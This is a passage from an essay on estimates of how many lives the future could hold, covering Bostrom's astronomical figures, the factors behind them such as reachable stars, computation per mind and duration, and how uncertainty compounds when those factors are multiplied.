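# Compounding uncertainty in estimates of the number of future lives

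## Where do the very large numbers come from?

Estimates of how many people could live, or will live, after the present generation come mostly from moral philosophy, where writers use them to argue about how much weight the long-run future deserves against the needs of people alive now. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) compares them with a demographic estimate that about 100 billion people have lived so far. The figures for the future range from about 10^14 to 10^58. The largest, and several in between, come from one philosopher, Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford for many years.

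The number 10^14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or a hundred trillion. Each increase of one in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing means subtracting them, so most of the calculations behind these figures need only addition and subtraction. This notation makes enormous gaps look small. 10^58 is 44 orders of magnitude larger than 10^14, while the observable universe is only about 37 orders of magnitude wider than an atom.

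The size of the future enters moral arguments through expected value, the average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives. Much of the debate is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most people who care about the exact size of the future accept the total view in population ethics, at least for the sake of argument. On that view, the best outcome has the most total well-being, so creating additional people with good lives makes the world better.

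### The 2003 calculation

In 2003 Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper about what is lost by delaying space settlement. Most of the energy from stars now goes unused, so every year of delay is a year of possible lives that never happen. To estimate the loss, Bostrom supposed that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, powered computers running human minds. Conscious beings of this kind, including software emulations of human brains, are now usually called digital minds.

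He needed three inputs. The supercluster holds roughly 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer drawing on a single star could perform about 10^42 operations per second, provided that engineers one day master molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10^17 operations per second, possibly fewer. Then:

- 10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second per star = 10^55 operations per second
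- 10^55 ÷ 10^17 operations per second per brain = 10^38 minds running at once

If each of those minds lives for about a century, a century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has a little over 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10^28 fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

Bostrom also gives an estimate that doesn't depend on software being conscious, which a reader may well doubt. It assumes that 10^10 people, slightly more than Earth's present population, could live around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would mean over 10^13 (ten trillion) fewer lives.

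Bostrom's short paper gives two figures for the same loss that differ by 16 orders of magnitude. One of the 16 comes from rounding, since 10^38 and 10^23 differ by only 15. The other 15 come from a single choice, whether to assume that a star supports 10^10 bodies or 10^25 minds. Bostrom doesn't try to narrow the gap. He says the exact numbers don't matter for his purposes as long as they are huge, and this is probably right for his own conclusion that lowering existential risk matters far more than hurrying.

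Both 2003 figures are rates of lives lost per unit of delay. His later figures are totals for the whole future, so it is a mistake to compare the two without converting them.

### Earth alone, and everything within reach

Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom estimated the number of lives in the most modest future he considered, in which nobody leaves Earth and there are no digital minds. He assumed the planet stays habitable for another billion years, a billion people can live on it sustainably, and a life lasts a century. A billion people for a billion years is 10^18 years of life, and dividing by 100 gives 10^16 lives.

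This calculation uses a cautious population, about an eighth of today's, but a less cautious duration. A billion years is roughly how long the biosphere has left, so humanity would have to last as long as the planet can support it. Newberry assumes that an Earth-bound humanity lasts a million years, with 11 billion lives per century, which gives the 10^14 at the bottom of the range.

The two largest totals appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage on the "cosmic endowment", his term for all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever obtain. This stock is finite because the universe's expansion is accelerating and carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Bostrom estimates that probes could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars at half the speed of light and about 2 × 10^20 at 99 per cent of it, and he uses 10^20 as his working figure.

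For biological people he then assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or that settlers could make so, and gives each such planet the same billion people for a billion years:

- 10^20 stars × 1/10 = 10^19 inhabited planets
- 10^19 planets × 10^16 lives per planet = 10^35 lives

This is in effect the 2013 figure for Earth multiplied by ten billion billion. Bostrom thinks it is a large underestimate. Settlers could take apart uninhabitable planets and build better ones from the material, which would add a couple of orders of magnitude. They could also live inside O'Neill cylinders, rotating space habitats that the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s, which would raise the total number of biological lives to perhaps 10^43.

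The digital figure takes more steps. Bostrom surrounds each star with a Dyson sphere, a swarm or shell of solar collectors that captures nearly all of its output, which for a star like the Sun is about 4 × 10^26 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, the Landauer limit, and at room temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing the first number by the second gives roughly 10^47 operations per second for each star, which is the rate that Bostrom uses. The rest follows:

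- 10^47 operations per second × 10^20 stars = 10^67 operations per second
- 10^67 × 10^18 seconds, the time for which a typical star keeps shining = 10^85 operations
- 10^18 operations per second for one emulated brain, over 100 years of its experience = about 10^27 operations per life
- 10^85 ÷ 10^27 = 10^58 lives

He describes this too as a lower bound. Computers that avoid erasing information could get round the Landauer limit, and a civilisation that waited for the universe to cool could do more computation with the same energy.

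Works that repeat the figure differ in how many of its assumptions they include. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) includes the main ones. It assumes that probes can travel between galaxies and build more probes from whatever they find there, and that the observable universe contains no other intelligent civilisation. It also notes that most of the potential could be realised only over very long timescales. It gives a range for the number of reachable stars, 10^18 to 10^20, but only point estimates for the number of lives. With 10^18 stars and the other assumptions unchanged, the biological total would be 10^33. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, gives only the final figures, 10^85 operations and the equivalent 10^58 emulated lives. It does not mention that these figures require a Dyson sphere around every star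 that a probe can reach.

The table sets out Bostrom's five figures by how many people or minds would be alive at one time and for how long.

| Bostrom's figure | Stars | Alive at once | Duration | Lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, digital | 10^13 | 10^38 | None given | 10^38 per century |
| 2003, biological | 10^13 | 10^23 | None given | 10^23 per century |
| 2013, Earth only | Earth alone | 10^9 | 10^9 years | 10^16 |
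| 2014, biological | 10^20, one in ten inhabited | 10^28 | 10^9 years | 10^35 |
| 2014, digital | 10^20 | 10^49 | 10^18 seconds (about 30 billion years) | 10^58 |

If the digital population in Bostrom's 2003 estimate also lasted for 10^18 seconds, it would amount to about 3 × 10^46 lives. That is between 11 and 12 orders of magnitude below his 2014 total, which used the same method. Seven of those orders come from widening the scope from one supercluster to the whole reachable universe. Bostrom also raised the computing power of a single star by a factor of 100,000, partly offset by a tenfold increase in the computing power a brain requires. In the biological version, he lowered the number of people per star from 10^10 in 2003 to an average of 10^8 in 2014, counting the nine stars in ten that he assumed would be empty. He had reasons for each choice, and none is a mistake, but these are large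 revisions to the same physical quantities within eleven years.

The total also depends on whether one counts lives, life-years or experience. The 2013 paper includes totals for the accessible universe in life-years: 10^34 for biological people and 10^54 for digital minds, or 10^32 and 10^52 lives of a century each. A digital mind might also run faster than a brain and so have many years of experience in one calendar year. The count here is of lives, each about a century long. Newberry counts "human-life-equivalents" and acknowledges that he assumes, without argument, that this unit keeps its moral meaning over cosmic timescales.

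### The lower-bound argument

Bostrom remarked in 2003 that uncertainty about the number of future lives does no harm to decisions, because all the candidate estimates are so large. In 2013 he showed this with arithmetic. Suppose an action lowers existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10^-8. With the smallest of his totals, 10^16 lives, the expected gain on the total view is 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8, equivalent to saving a hundred million lives. Using 10^58 instead would make the gain 42 orders of magnitude larger, but the action already looks better than nearly anything else a person could do with the smallest total.

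According to the lower-bound argument, the spread of the estimates doesn't matter for decisions, because even the lowest figure is far larger than what is at stake in the present. Newberry's 10^14, the lowest estimate in the range, is still more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive. The argument makes a good deal of sense. If 10^16 is enough to settle a choice, a person who learns that the true number is 10^30 has no reason to choose differently, and spending years on the difference would be wasted effort.

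All of Bostrom's totals, including the low ones, are estimates of capacity, meaning the number of lives that certain resources could support if someone used them fully. Newberry himself objects that they concern how many people could exist and leave open how many to expect. He also finds them extremely conservative as capacities, since a billion people per star system is below almost every published estimate of what Earth alone can support. An estimate can be conservative as a capacity and still be too high as a forecast. The figure of 10^16, for example, is based on a cautious population and excludes other planets and digital minds, but it assumes that humanity survives for a billion years. If humanity dies out two centuries from now, the number of future lives will be in the tens of billions, however many the Earth could have held.

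A decision depends on the expected number of future lives, an average over short and long futures weighted by their probabilities, and estimates of available stars or energy don't provide those probabilities. The 10^-8 in Bostrom's example illustrates how small a reduction in risk would be enough, but nobody has measured a real action that lowers the risk by that much. Both numbers in the product are therefore uncertain, and the second could be much smaller, with no obvious lower bound. Whether the smallest estimates of future lives are still large enough to settle a decision once the probabilities are included, or the spread between estimates matters again, depends on how uncertain each factor is and how those uncertainties combine when the factors are multiplied.

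## How uncertain is each factor?

Every estimate of the size of the future multiplies some version of the same quantities: how many stars a civilisation can reach, how much energy or computation it gets from each one, how much a single mind needs, how long the civilisation lasts, and what share of its resources supports minds. Astronomers have measured part of the first. The others depend on future technology and choices.

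### The stars within reach

Even light leaving Earth today can reach only part of the universe. Cosmologists call the boundary of that part the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), it exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates. The philosopher Toby Ord, who worked at Bostrom's institute, calls the region inside it the affectable universe. According to his paper *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), this region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe.

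Ord multiplies a published density of galaxies by this volume and gets about 20 billion galaxies, with 10^21 to 10^23 stars between them. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping instead divides the measured mass of stars in a region of space by half the mass of the Sun, a typical mass for one star. He gets about a billion stars per cubic megaparsec, a cube a little over three million light years on each side. That comes to about 5 × 10^20 stars in Ord's volume, about half the low end of his range. The number of galaxies is also uncertain, because astronomers may have missed many small, faint ones and any minimum size for a galaxy is somewhat arbitrary.

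This disagreement matters less than it seems, because most stars are dimmer than the Sun. Ord puts the total starlight of the affectable universe at about 4 × 10^46 watts, the output of 10^20 Suns. Bostrom's working figure of 10^20 Sun-like stars therefore gives about the right amount of energy, even if the true number of stars is a hundred times larger.

The speed of travel has a much larger effect, because the volume a civilisation can reach by spreading at a constant speed grows with the cube of that speed. Ord calculates that at 10 per cent of light speed, it could reach a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed. At 2 per cent it could reach about 1 part in 125,000. At still lower speeds the amount depends on how nearby galaxies are arranged, and below about 0.2 per cent a civilisation may never leave the Milky Way.

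The expansion of space slows a coasting spacecraft relative to the galaxies it passes, so holding a constant speed takes thrust. Bostrom's two star counts appear to assume coasting. In his figures, going from 50 to 99 per cent of light speed multiplies the number of reachable stars by 33, but if his probes held their speed, it would multiply the number by only about 8. In a universe that expands exponentially, a coasting probe launched at half the speed of light gets 27 per cent as far as light does, and one launched at 99 per cent gets 87 per cent as far. The ratio of the two reachable volumes is 34, very close to Bostrom's 33.

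Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that settling the entire reachable universe would be relatively simple for a civilisation that already spanned many stars, but that is a large condition. Ord points out that a craft travelling between galaxies would have to survive for millions of years, then slow down and found a settlement. He thinks the journey would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans, which is a problem for estimates that assume biological people will live in distant galaxies.

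All these distances assume the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there would be no event horizon and no finite limit on the number of galaxies within reach. This possibility has become more serious since Ord wrote. In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) fit a model to data from two sky surveys that suggest dark energy changes over time. In their model, the expansion stops about 11 billion years from now, and the universe collapses about 9 billion years after that. They say that the observations still need checking, and the data only loosely constrain the model's parameters. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) considers the same kind of evidence and still allows that the universe could expand until everything is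 torn apart, keep expanding without this happening, or collapse.

### What other civilisations might take

Ord's star counts are upper limits that assume no other civilisations compete for the stars. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to estimate how much of the space other civilisations will occupy. It models "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only where they meet each other.

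Their argument starts from the timing of human life. Suppose that evolution has to pass several hard steps before it produces a technological species, and that each would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that all of them happen in time is then proportional to the available time raised to the power of the number of steps. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many small stars will burn for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future, and humanity seems to have arrived very early. Hanson and his co-authors explain this early arrival by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so species like ours can arise only before then.

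They then fit three quantities. They take the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. They estimate how often grabby civilisations appear by treating humanity's date as a typical starting date for one. And they infer that these civilisations expand fast because astronomers see none, and slow ones would be visible long before they arrived. On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will end up with between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies. That is roughly three to five orders of magnitude fewer than Ord's 20 billion. This reduction replaces the one for slow travel rather than adding to it, because the model already includes a speed of expansion.

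Competition would also change how much a civilisation loses by waiting. Ord calculates that in an empty universe, a delay of a million years loses only 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. He sees little reason to hurry. But Hanson and colleagues expect that humanity would meet grabby civilisations in somewhere between 200 million and 2 billion years, and by then a civilisation that had waited could find most of the nearby space occupied.

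One species' date of arrival and the lack of visible alien civilizations are thin evidence for this conclusion. Kipping notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the hard-steps model, and he builds a simpler model that doesn't use it. In it, self-spreading technology starts at a constant rate per galaxy, beginning 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and expands at a fixed speed. At nearly the speed of light, one start in every billion galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by today. At a tenth of light speed, it takes one in every million.

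Kipping uses these figures to argue that such technology must be extremely rare, since otherwise humans would probably not be here. They also give a rough idea of how many competitors the reachable region could hold. With his density of galaxies, the affectable universe contains about 5 billion galaxies, so it would hold around five competitors at the near-light threshold. The region reachable at a tenth of light speed is a thousand times smaller, and would also hold around five at the slow threshold. Humanity would lose about one order of magnitude, or less if competitors are rarer. This comparison leaves out civilisations that haven't started yet, and Kipping warns against extending his model into the far future. Still, most of the gap between the two models comes from when they assume civilisations start. If starts become much more common over time, many civilisations set out late and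 each gets a small territory, whereas a constant rate lets a few early ones take most of the space. Nobody has observed a competitor, so the factor could also be 1, meaning no loss.

### What a star supplies and what a mind needs

Bostrom estimates that one star could power 10^42 operations per second using a particular machine that engineers had at least sketched, or 10^47 using the best machine that physics allows at room temperature. Because the estimates are for such different machines, the gap of five orders of magnitude isn't surprising.

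Even 10^47 isn't an upper limit. Ord notes that a star radiates less than 0.1 per cent of its mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent, so a civilisation able to use black holes might get at least 50 times as much energy from the same material. Computing at lower temperatures could bring a far larger gain, because the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature and the sky is cooling as the universe expands. The sky is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, about a hundred times colder than a room. In around 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of about 10^-30 degrees, and the same energy could then in principle do about 10^30 times as much computation as it can today.

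The gain of thirty orders of magnitude from waiting for the universe to cool is larger than the gap between Bostrom's biological and digital totals. Ord treats it only as an upper bound. Other physicists have disputed the advantage of waiting, and it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such low temperatures. The gain also requires the universe to keep expanding for over a trillion years, which would not happen if it collapses as Luu, Qiu and Tye describe.

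Estimates of the computing power a mind needs are closer together. Bostrom used 10^17 operations per second in 2003 and 10^18 in 2014. The most thorough study is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of making the estimate. He concluded that 10^15 operations per second, a thousandth of Bostrom's 2014 figure, is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

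Part of the gap arises because Carlsmith asks what it takes to match the brain's performance, while Bostrom wants to emulate a particular person's brain, which could require much more detail. They also mean different things by "operation". Bostrom's limit of 10^47 counts single bits erased, while Carlsmith counts floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. An ordinary computer erases many bits in each floating-point operation, so dividing Bostrom's limit by Carlsmith's estimate overstates the number of minds, perhaps by an order of magnitude or two.

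It is possible to skip computation altogether and count watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Newberry supposes that digital minds will need about the same and that 1 per cent of the Sun's output is available to them:

- 4 × 10^26 watts × 1/100 = 4 × 10^24 watts
- 4 × 10^24 watts ÷ 20 watts per mind = 2 × 10^23 minds

Newberry rounds this to about 10^23, while Bostrom's 2003 figures give 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^25 minds per star. The gap arises because Newberry uses only 1 per cent of the Sun's output. With all of it, the same method gives 2 × 10^25. This agreement mostly reflects the similar efficiency that the two writers assumed for their machines. Spread over 10^25 minds, the Sun's output comes to 40 watts each, close to what a brain uses. Bostrom's 2014 figures give 10^29 minds per star, or 4 thousandths of a watt each, so nearly all of the extra four orders of magnitude comes from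 assuming computers thousands of times more efficient than brains. If Carlsmith's 10^15 operations were enough for a mind, the same star could support 10^32 minds.

For biological people, the published figures are even further apart. Bostrom assumed 10^10 people around an average star in 2003 and an average of 10^8 in 2014. Newberry gets about 2 × 10^19 by multiplying a population of 11 billion by two billion, because the Sun puts out roughly two billion times the energy that reaches Earth. Each person would have over ten million watts of sunlight, about as much as each person on Earth will have at a population of 11 billion.

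The estimates of 10^8 and 2 × 10^19 differ by 11 orders of magnitude because they assume different limits on population. Bostrom assumes that settlers live on planets and are limited by land, while Newberry assumes that they live mainly in artificial habitats and are limited by energy. When Bostrom allows for space habitats, his total for biological lives rises from 10^35 to 10^43, which implies about 10^16 people around each star. Newberry says that he multiplies the Sun's capacity by the number of stars in the Milky Way, which would give at least 10^30 people, but he reports 10^25. This apparent slip of five orders of magnitude is as large as some of the real disagreements.

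### How long civilisation lasts

The natural limits are fairly well known. Earth's biosphere has about a billion years left and the Sun about five billion. Star formation will continue for between 1 and 100 trillion years, according to Ord, and a civilisation might keep going on stored energy after that. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that conscious life made of matter can't plausibly last for ever in any universe, though the limits they describe would apply only long after the stars have died. If the universe collapsed in 20 billion years, a maximum of 10 trillion years would shrink by a factor of 500. Bostrom's digital total would hardly change, since the 10^18 seconds he allows are only about 30 billion years.

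Most species disappear long before they reach a natural limit. Newberry bases his figure of a million years for an Earth-bound humanity on several kinds of evidence about natural extinction. Humans have already survived for so long that a natural extinction risk above 1 in 14,000 per year would be very hard to believe. The researchers who calculated this think the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year, which implies an average of at least 87,000 more years. Mammal species typically last between 1 and 10 million years, and mass extinctions occur every 30 to 100 million years.

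None of that evidence covers dangers that people create. Most of the estimates Newberry reviews put the risk of extinction over the next hundred years between 1 and 20 per cent. At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity would last 500 years on average, and at 1 per cent it would last 10,000 years. Constant risk is a crude assumption, and Newberry thinks humanity could reduce the risk and keep it low, but the calculation shows how far below the natural limits the duration might fall. The range from 500 years to 100 trillion years spans about 11 orders of magnitude, and the lower part of it depends far more on human behaviour than on physics.

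Duration also depends on settlement. A civilisation that spreads across thousands of planets should usually last longer because, as Ord points out, a disaster that destroys one planet would leave it mostly intact. Even then, its values might change so much that its founders would consider it a different civilisation.

### The share spent on minds

A civilisation that controls a star might use most of the star's energy for something other than supporting people. It could leave planets wild, build monuments, run experiments or store energy for later. The share of energy that supports people gets less attention than any other factor. Bostrom assigns the whole output of every star to minds, which makes sense for an estimate of capacity. Newberry uses 1 per cent, which he calls conservative, and suggests a trillionth for a very sceptical reader. These values differ by up to 12 orders of magnitude,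 and no argument supports any particular number.

Present-day humanity provides a weak check on Newberry's 1 per cent. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each use about 1.6 × 10^11 watts. This is slightly over 1 per cent of the 12 trillion watts that humanity controls by Ord's figures, but less than a millionth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The first comparison supports Newberry's figure and the second makes it look very high. It's hard to say which is the better guide, because nobody knows how a civilisation that captured a star's entire output would want to use it.

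The table lists the ranges. Not all the rows should be multiplied together, because biological people per star is an alternative to the rows on computation.

| Factor | Low | High | Width (orders of magnitude) | Why the values differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars in the affectable universe | 5 × 10^20 | 10^23 | 2 | Counts of faint stars and galaxies |
| Fraction reachable at top speed | 10^-5 | 1 | 5 | Speeds from 2 to 100 per cent of light speed |
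| Fraction left by other civilisations | 5 × 10^-6 | 1 | 5 | Whether others exist, and when they start |
| Operations per second per star | 10^42 | 10^47 | 5 | A sketched design or a physical limit |
| Gain from waiting for a colder universe | 1 | 10^30 | 30 | Whether such computing is possible |
| Operations per second per mind | 10^15 | 10^18 | 3 | Matching a brain's performance or emulating it |
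| Biological people per star | 10^8 | 2 × 10^19 | 11 | Land or energy as the limit |
| Duration of civilisation in years | 500 | 10^14 | 11 | Human-made risk, and where people live |
| Share of resources spent on minds | 10^-12 | 1 | 12 | No evidence |

The first row has the narrowest range and is the only one that depends mainly on measurement. Better telescopes will narrow it further, and more neuroscience should help with the computation a brain performs. Most of the other factors depend on inventions and decisions that may be thousands or millions of years away, so research now can do little to reduce their uncertainty. A narrow range doesn't always mean good evidence. Only a few people have published values for some of these factors, and several of them worked at the same institute and cite each other.

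### Questions with a yes or a no

Two of the largest uncertainties don't fit in the table because they are not really about amounts. One is whether people or their machines ever settle other star systems. If they don't, the number of stars is one, and every scenario involving other stars drops out. Suppose someone thinks settlement is as likely as not and expresses this as a range from 1 star to 10^21. The midpoint in orders of magnitude is about 3 × 10^10 stars, a fraction of the Milky Way, and hardly anyone expects a civilisation to stop there. Keeping two separate scenarios, each with its own probability, is more accurate.

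For his model, Newberry asks readers how likely they think it is that humanity's future will be confined to Earth, the solar system, the Milky Way or the affectable universe. He argues that a negligible probability for settling the solar system would be overconfident, since spacecraft have already travelled through it and no law of physics prevents settlement. This is a persuasive argument that settlement is possible, but a civilisation able to settle the solar system may never want to.

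The other question is whether digital minds can be conscious. If they can't, computers around a star would add no people to the count, and the number of people per star would fall from 10^25 or more to between 10^8 and 2 × 10^19. Newberry's evidence that they can is weak. He cites surveys in which most machine-learning researchers expected computers to match human abilities eventually, and he infers that digital persons deserve a non-negligible probability. He admits that a capable machine might not be a person in the moral sense. The researchers were predicting what machines could do, which is very little evidence about whether machines would be conscious. Carlsmith's estimate has the same limit, because it concerns performance at tasks.

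Newberry's model has no separate input for the probability that digital consciousness is possible. A reader who thinks it is probably impossible has to enter a very small share of resources for digital persons, as if the machines were conscious but rare. This gives the same average, but it describes a future in which a small population of digital people certainly exists, whereas the reader believes there is a large chance that none exist and a small chance that they vastly outnumber everyone who has ever lived.

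## What happens to the uncertainty when the factors are multiplied?

Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, which for powers of ten are the exponents. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate with five factors is therefore a sum of five uncertain numbers, and the ordinary rules for sums apply.

The most useful of these rules is that the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically lies from its average. Quantities are independent if learning one of them gives no information about the others. For a product of independent quantities, the variance of the product's logarithm is the sum of the variances of the factors' logarithms.

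### Five invented factors

Suppose an estimate has five factors, each with a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude. Their 90 per cent ranges span 4, 6, 4, 5 and 8 orders of magnitude, and each factor has a 5 per cent chance of lying below its range and the same chance of lying above it. These widths are invented, but they are similar to several of the real ones.

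The simplest way to get a range for the product is to multiply all the low ends together and then all the high ends. The widths add up to 4 + 6 + 4 + 5 + 8 = 27 orders of magnitude. If the factors are independent, this is much too wide. The 90 per cent range of a bell curve is always 3.29 standard deviations, so the widths combine in the same way as standard deviations do:

- 4² + 6² + 4² + 5² + 8² = 157
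- √157 ≈ 12.5 orders of magnitude

The range shrinks because some factors will probably turn out higher than expected and others lower, and these errors partly cancel. A lecture example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008) assumes that a single guess at a quantity of 10^12 would miss by four orders of magnitude. It then splits the quantity into 16 equal factors and makes each guess a quarter of an order of magnitude too high or too low at random. In the four trials shown, the product misses by at most 1.5 orders of magnitude.

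Risk analysts call the mistake of multiplying all the high ends "compounded conservatism". In *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, Bogen (1994) explains that if every input is at some high percentile, the product will be at a higher one. In *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Cullen (1994) also compares the result with the product's true value at the original percentile. In the example, multiplying the five 95th percentiles gives roughly the 99.98th percentile of the product, which is about 17 million times its true 95th percentile.

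The widest factor adds most to the product's range, because the widths are squared before they are added. Learning the exact value of a factor that spans four orders of magnitude would narrow the product's range only from 12.5 orders to 11.9, while learning the one that spans eight would narrow it to 9.6. Better counts of faint galaxies will therefore do little to narrow estimates of future lives as long as the share of resources spent on minds could vary by 12 orders.

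Splitting a hard question into parts can still be a good way to answer it. A textbook from MIT OpenCourseWare (2014) starts with a guess that the United Kingdom has a land area of between 10^4 and 10^7 square kilometres. Estimating the country's width and height separately narrows this to between 180,000 and 340,000, and the true figure is 243,610. The method works because the textbook's author has driven across the country and knows how long the train to Edinburgh takes, but nobody has comparable experience of how a civilisation would use a star. Splitting an estimate of future lives into factors makes its assumptions easier to see but adds little knowledge about them.

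### Independence is also an assumption

If the five factors were perfectly correlated, they would all be high or all low together, so no errors would cancel and the range would again be 27 orders of magnitude. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of every pair, the range would be about 21 orders of magnitude.

Some of the factors probably rise and fall together, which would widen the range. A civilisation able to travel close to the speed of light could probably also build very efficient computers, and one that settles many planets should last longer. Other links would narrow the range. If fast travel is easy, for example, rival civilisations may also have spread quickly and left less space for humanity. Nobody has measured any of these correlations, so the size and direction of the correction are matters of judgement.

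Dependence between the factors can greatly affect the distribution of their product, even when each factor is well understood. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, multiplies two lognormal quantities with medians of 2 and 5 and calculates the probability that the product exceeds 14. It is 6.5 per cent if the quantities are independent, but could be anywhere from zero to 25 per cent if their relationship is unknown. Even a measured correlation of zero doesn't show that they are independent, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other in more complicated ways.

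Ferson also asked members of an email list for risk analysts how to multiply two numbers when only the lowest and highest possible values of each are known. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied multiplied the ends of the ranges, and almost a third assumed probability distributions within them. He agrees with the majority for risk analysis, because nothing in the question justifies treating the middle of a range as more likely. He accepts that a distribution may be reasonable for representing a single unknown number, and the number of future lives is such a number. But the 12.5 orders of magnitude in the example then depend on the assumptions that the factors follow bell curves and are independent.

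### The mean is far above the median

The product is equally likely to fall above or below its median, which for independent lognormal factors is the product of their medians. The mean, or expected value, is much higher. For example, if a number is equally likely to be 1/100 or 100, the midpoint in orders of magnitude is 1, but the mean is about 50, because the high value raises the average far more than the low value reduces it.

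Gibert et al. (2024), in *Information theory, Signal Analysis and Inverse Problem*, give the general formula. A lognormal quantity with median m has a mean of m × exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. If s is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude, σ is 2.303 × s, and the mean is 10^(1.15 s²) times the median. In the example with five independent factors:

- s = 12.53 ÷ 3.29 = 3.81
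- s² = 14.5
- 1.151 × 14.5 = 16.7

The mean is therefore about 10^16.7 times the median. If the median were 10^16 lives, the mean would be about 5 × 10^32. The chance that the true number exceeds the mean is about 6 in a million, so a forecast equal to the mean would almost certainly be far too high.

Nearly all of the mean comes from those 6 cases in a million. Half of it comes from outcomes more than 10^33 times the median, which have a combined probability of about 10^-18. To reach such an outcome, nearly every factor has to be extraordinarily high at once. *Extreme deviations and applications* derives a similar result for factors that share one distribution, where very large products come mainly from cases in which all the factors are about the same size. In the five-factor example the widths differ, so the widest factor contributes the most. It would typically have to be between 13 and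 14 orders of magnitude above its median, although its 90 per cent range extends only four orders above the median.

Hardly anyone who gives a 90 per cent range has a considered view about values far outside it. The 2014 textbook from MIT OpenCourseWare warns that a lognormal's tails are too thin to represent a person's real uncertainty, since they leave too little room for a huge error. It uses the lognormal anyway because it needs only the middle of the distribution. But the expected number of future lives is a mean, and it comes almost entirely from the upper tail. With thicker tails, the mean could be far larger or even infinite.

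The mean is also very sensitive to the width of the ranges, because the formula squares s. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) suggests making intuitive ranges about 1.5 times as wide, on a logarithmic scale for positive quantities. It assumes that ranges meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the truth contain it only a third of the time. If the five ranges in the example needed the same correction, the median would not change, but the mean would rise from 10^16.7 to 10^37.6 times the median, adding about 21 orders of magnitude to the expected number of lives.

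### An upper limit largely sets the answer

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but the number of lives does, because a finite amount of matter and energy can support only so many. If physics limits the number of lives in the example to 10^10 times the median, and every outcome above this limit is counted as equal to it, the mean falls by nearly nine orders of magnitude, from 10^16.7 to about 10^7.8 times the median. The median doesn't change, because only about 0.4 per cent of the distribution lies above the limit.

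| Assumption about the five factors | 90% range of the product (orders of magnitude) | Mean ÷ median, no limit | Mean ÷ median, limit at 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5 | 10^16.7 | 10^7.8 |
| Independent, each range 1.5 times as wide | 18.8 | 10^37.6 | 10^8.7 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 21.0 | 10^47.1 | 10^8.8 |
| Perfectly correlated | 27.0 | 10^77.6 | 10^9.1 |

Without a limit, the four means differ by about 61 orders of magnitude. With one, they differ by only 1.3, and all four are within about two orders of magnitude of the limit. The mean now looks much more reliable only because the limit determines most of it. In the first row, the 0.4 per cent of cases that reach the limit contribute about two-thirds of the mean. Moving the limit to 10^8 times the median gives a mean of about 10^6.4, and moving it to 10^12 gives about 10^9.1.

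Anyone who calculates an expected number of future lives in this way therefore needs a well-supported maximum more than a good central estimate. The real maximum is disputed. Bostrom described his 10^58 as a lower bound on what the reachable universe could support, and waiting for the universe to cool could in principle multiply the available computation by up to 10^30. Whether a mean that depends so heavily on rare outcomes should guide action is a separate question about ethics and decision theory.

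### What point estimates hide

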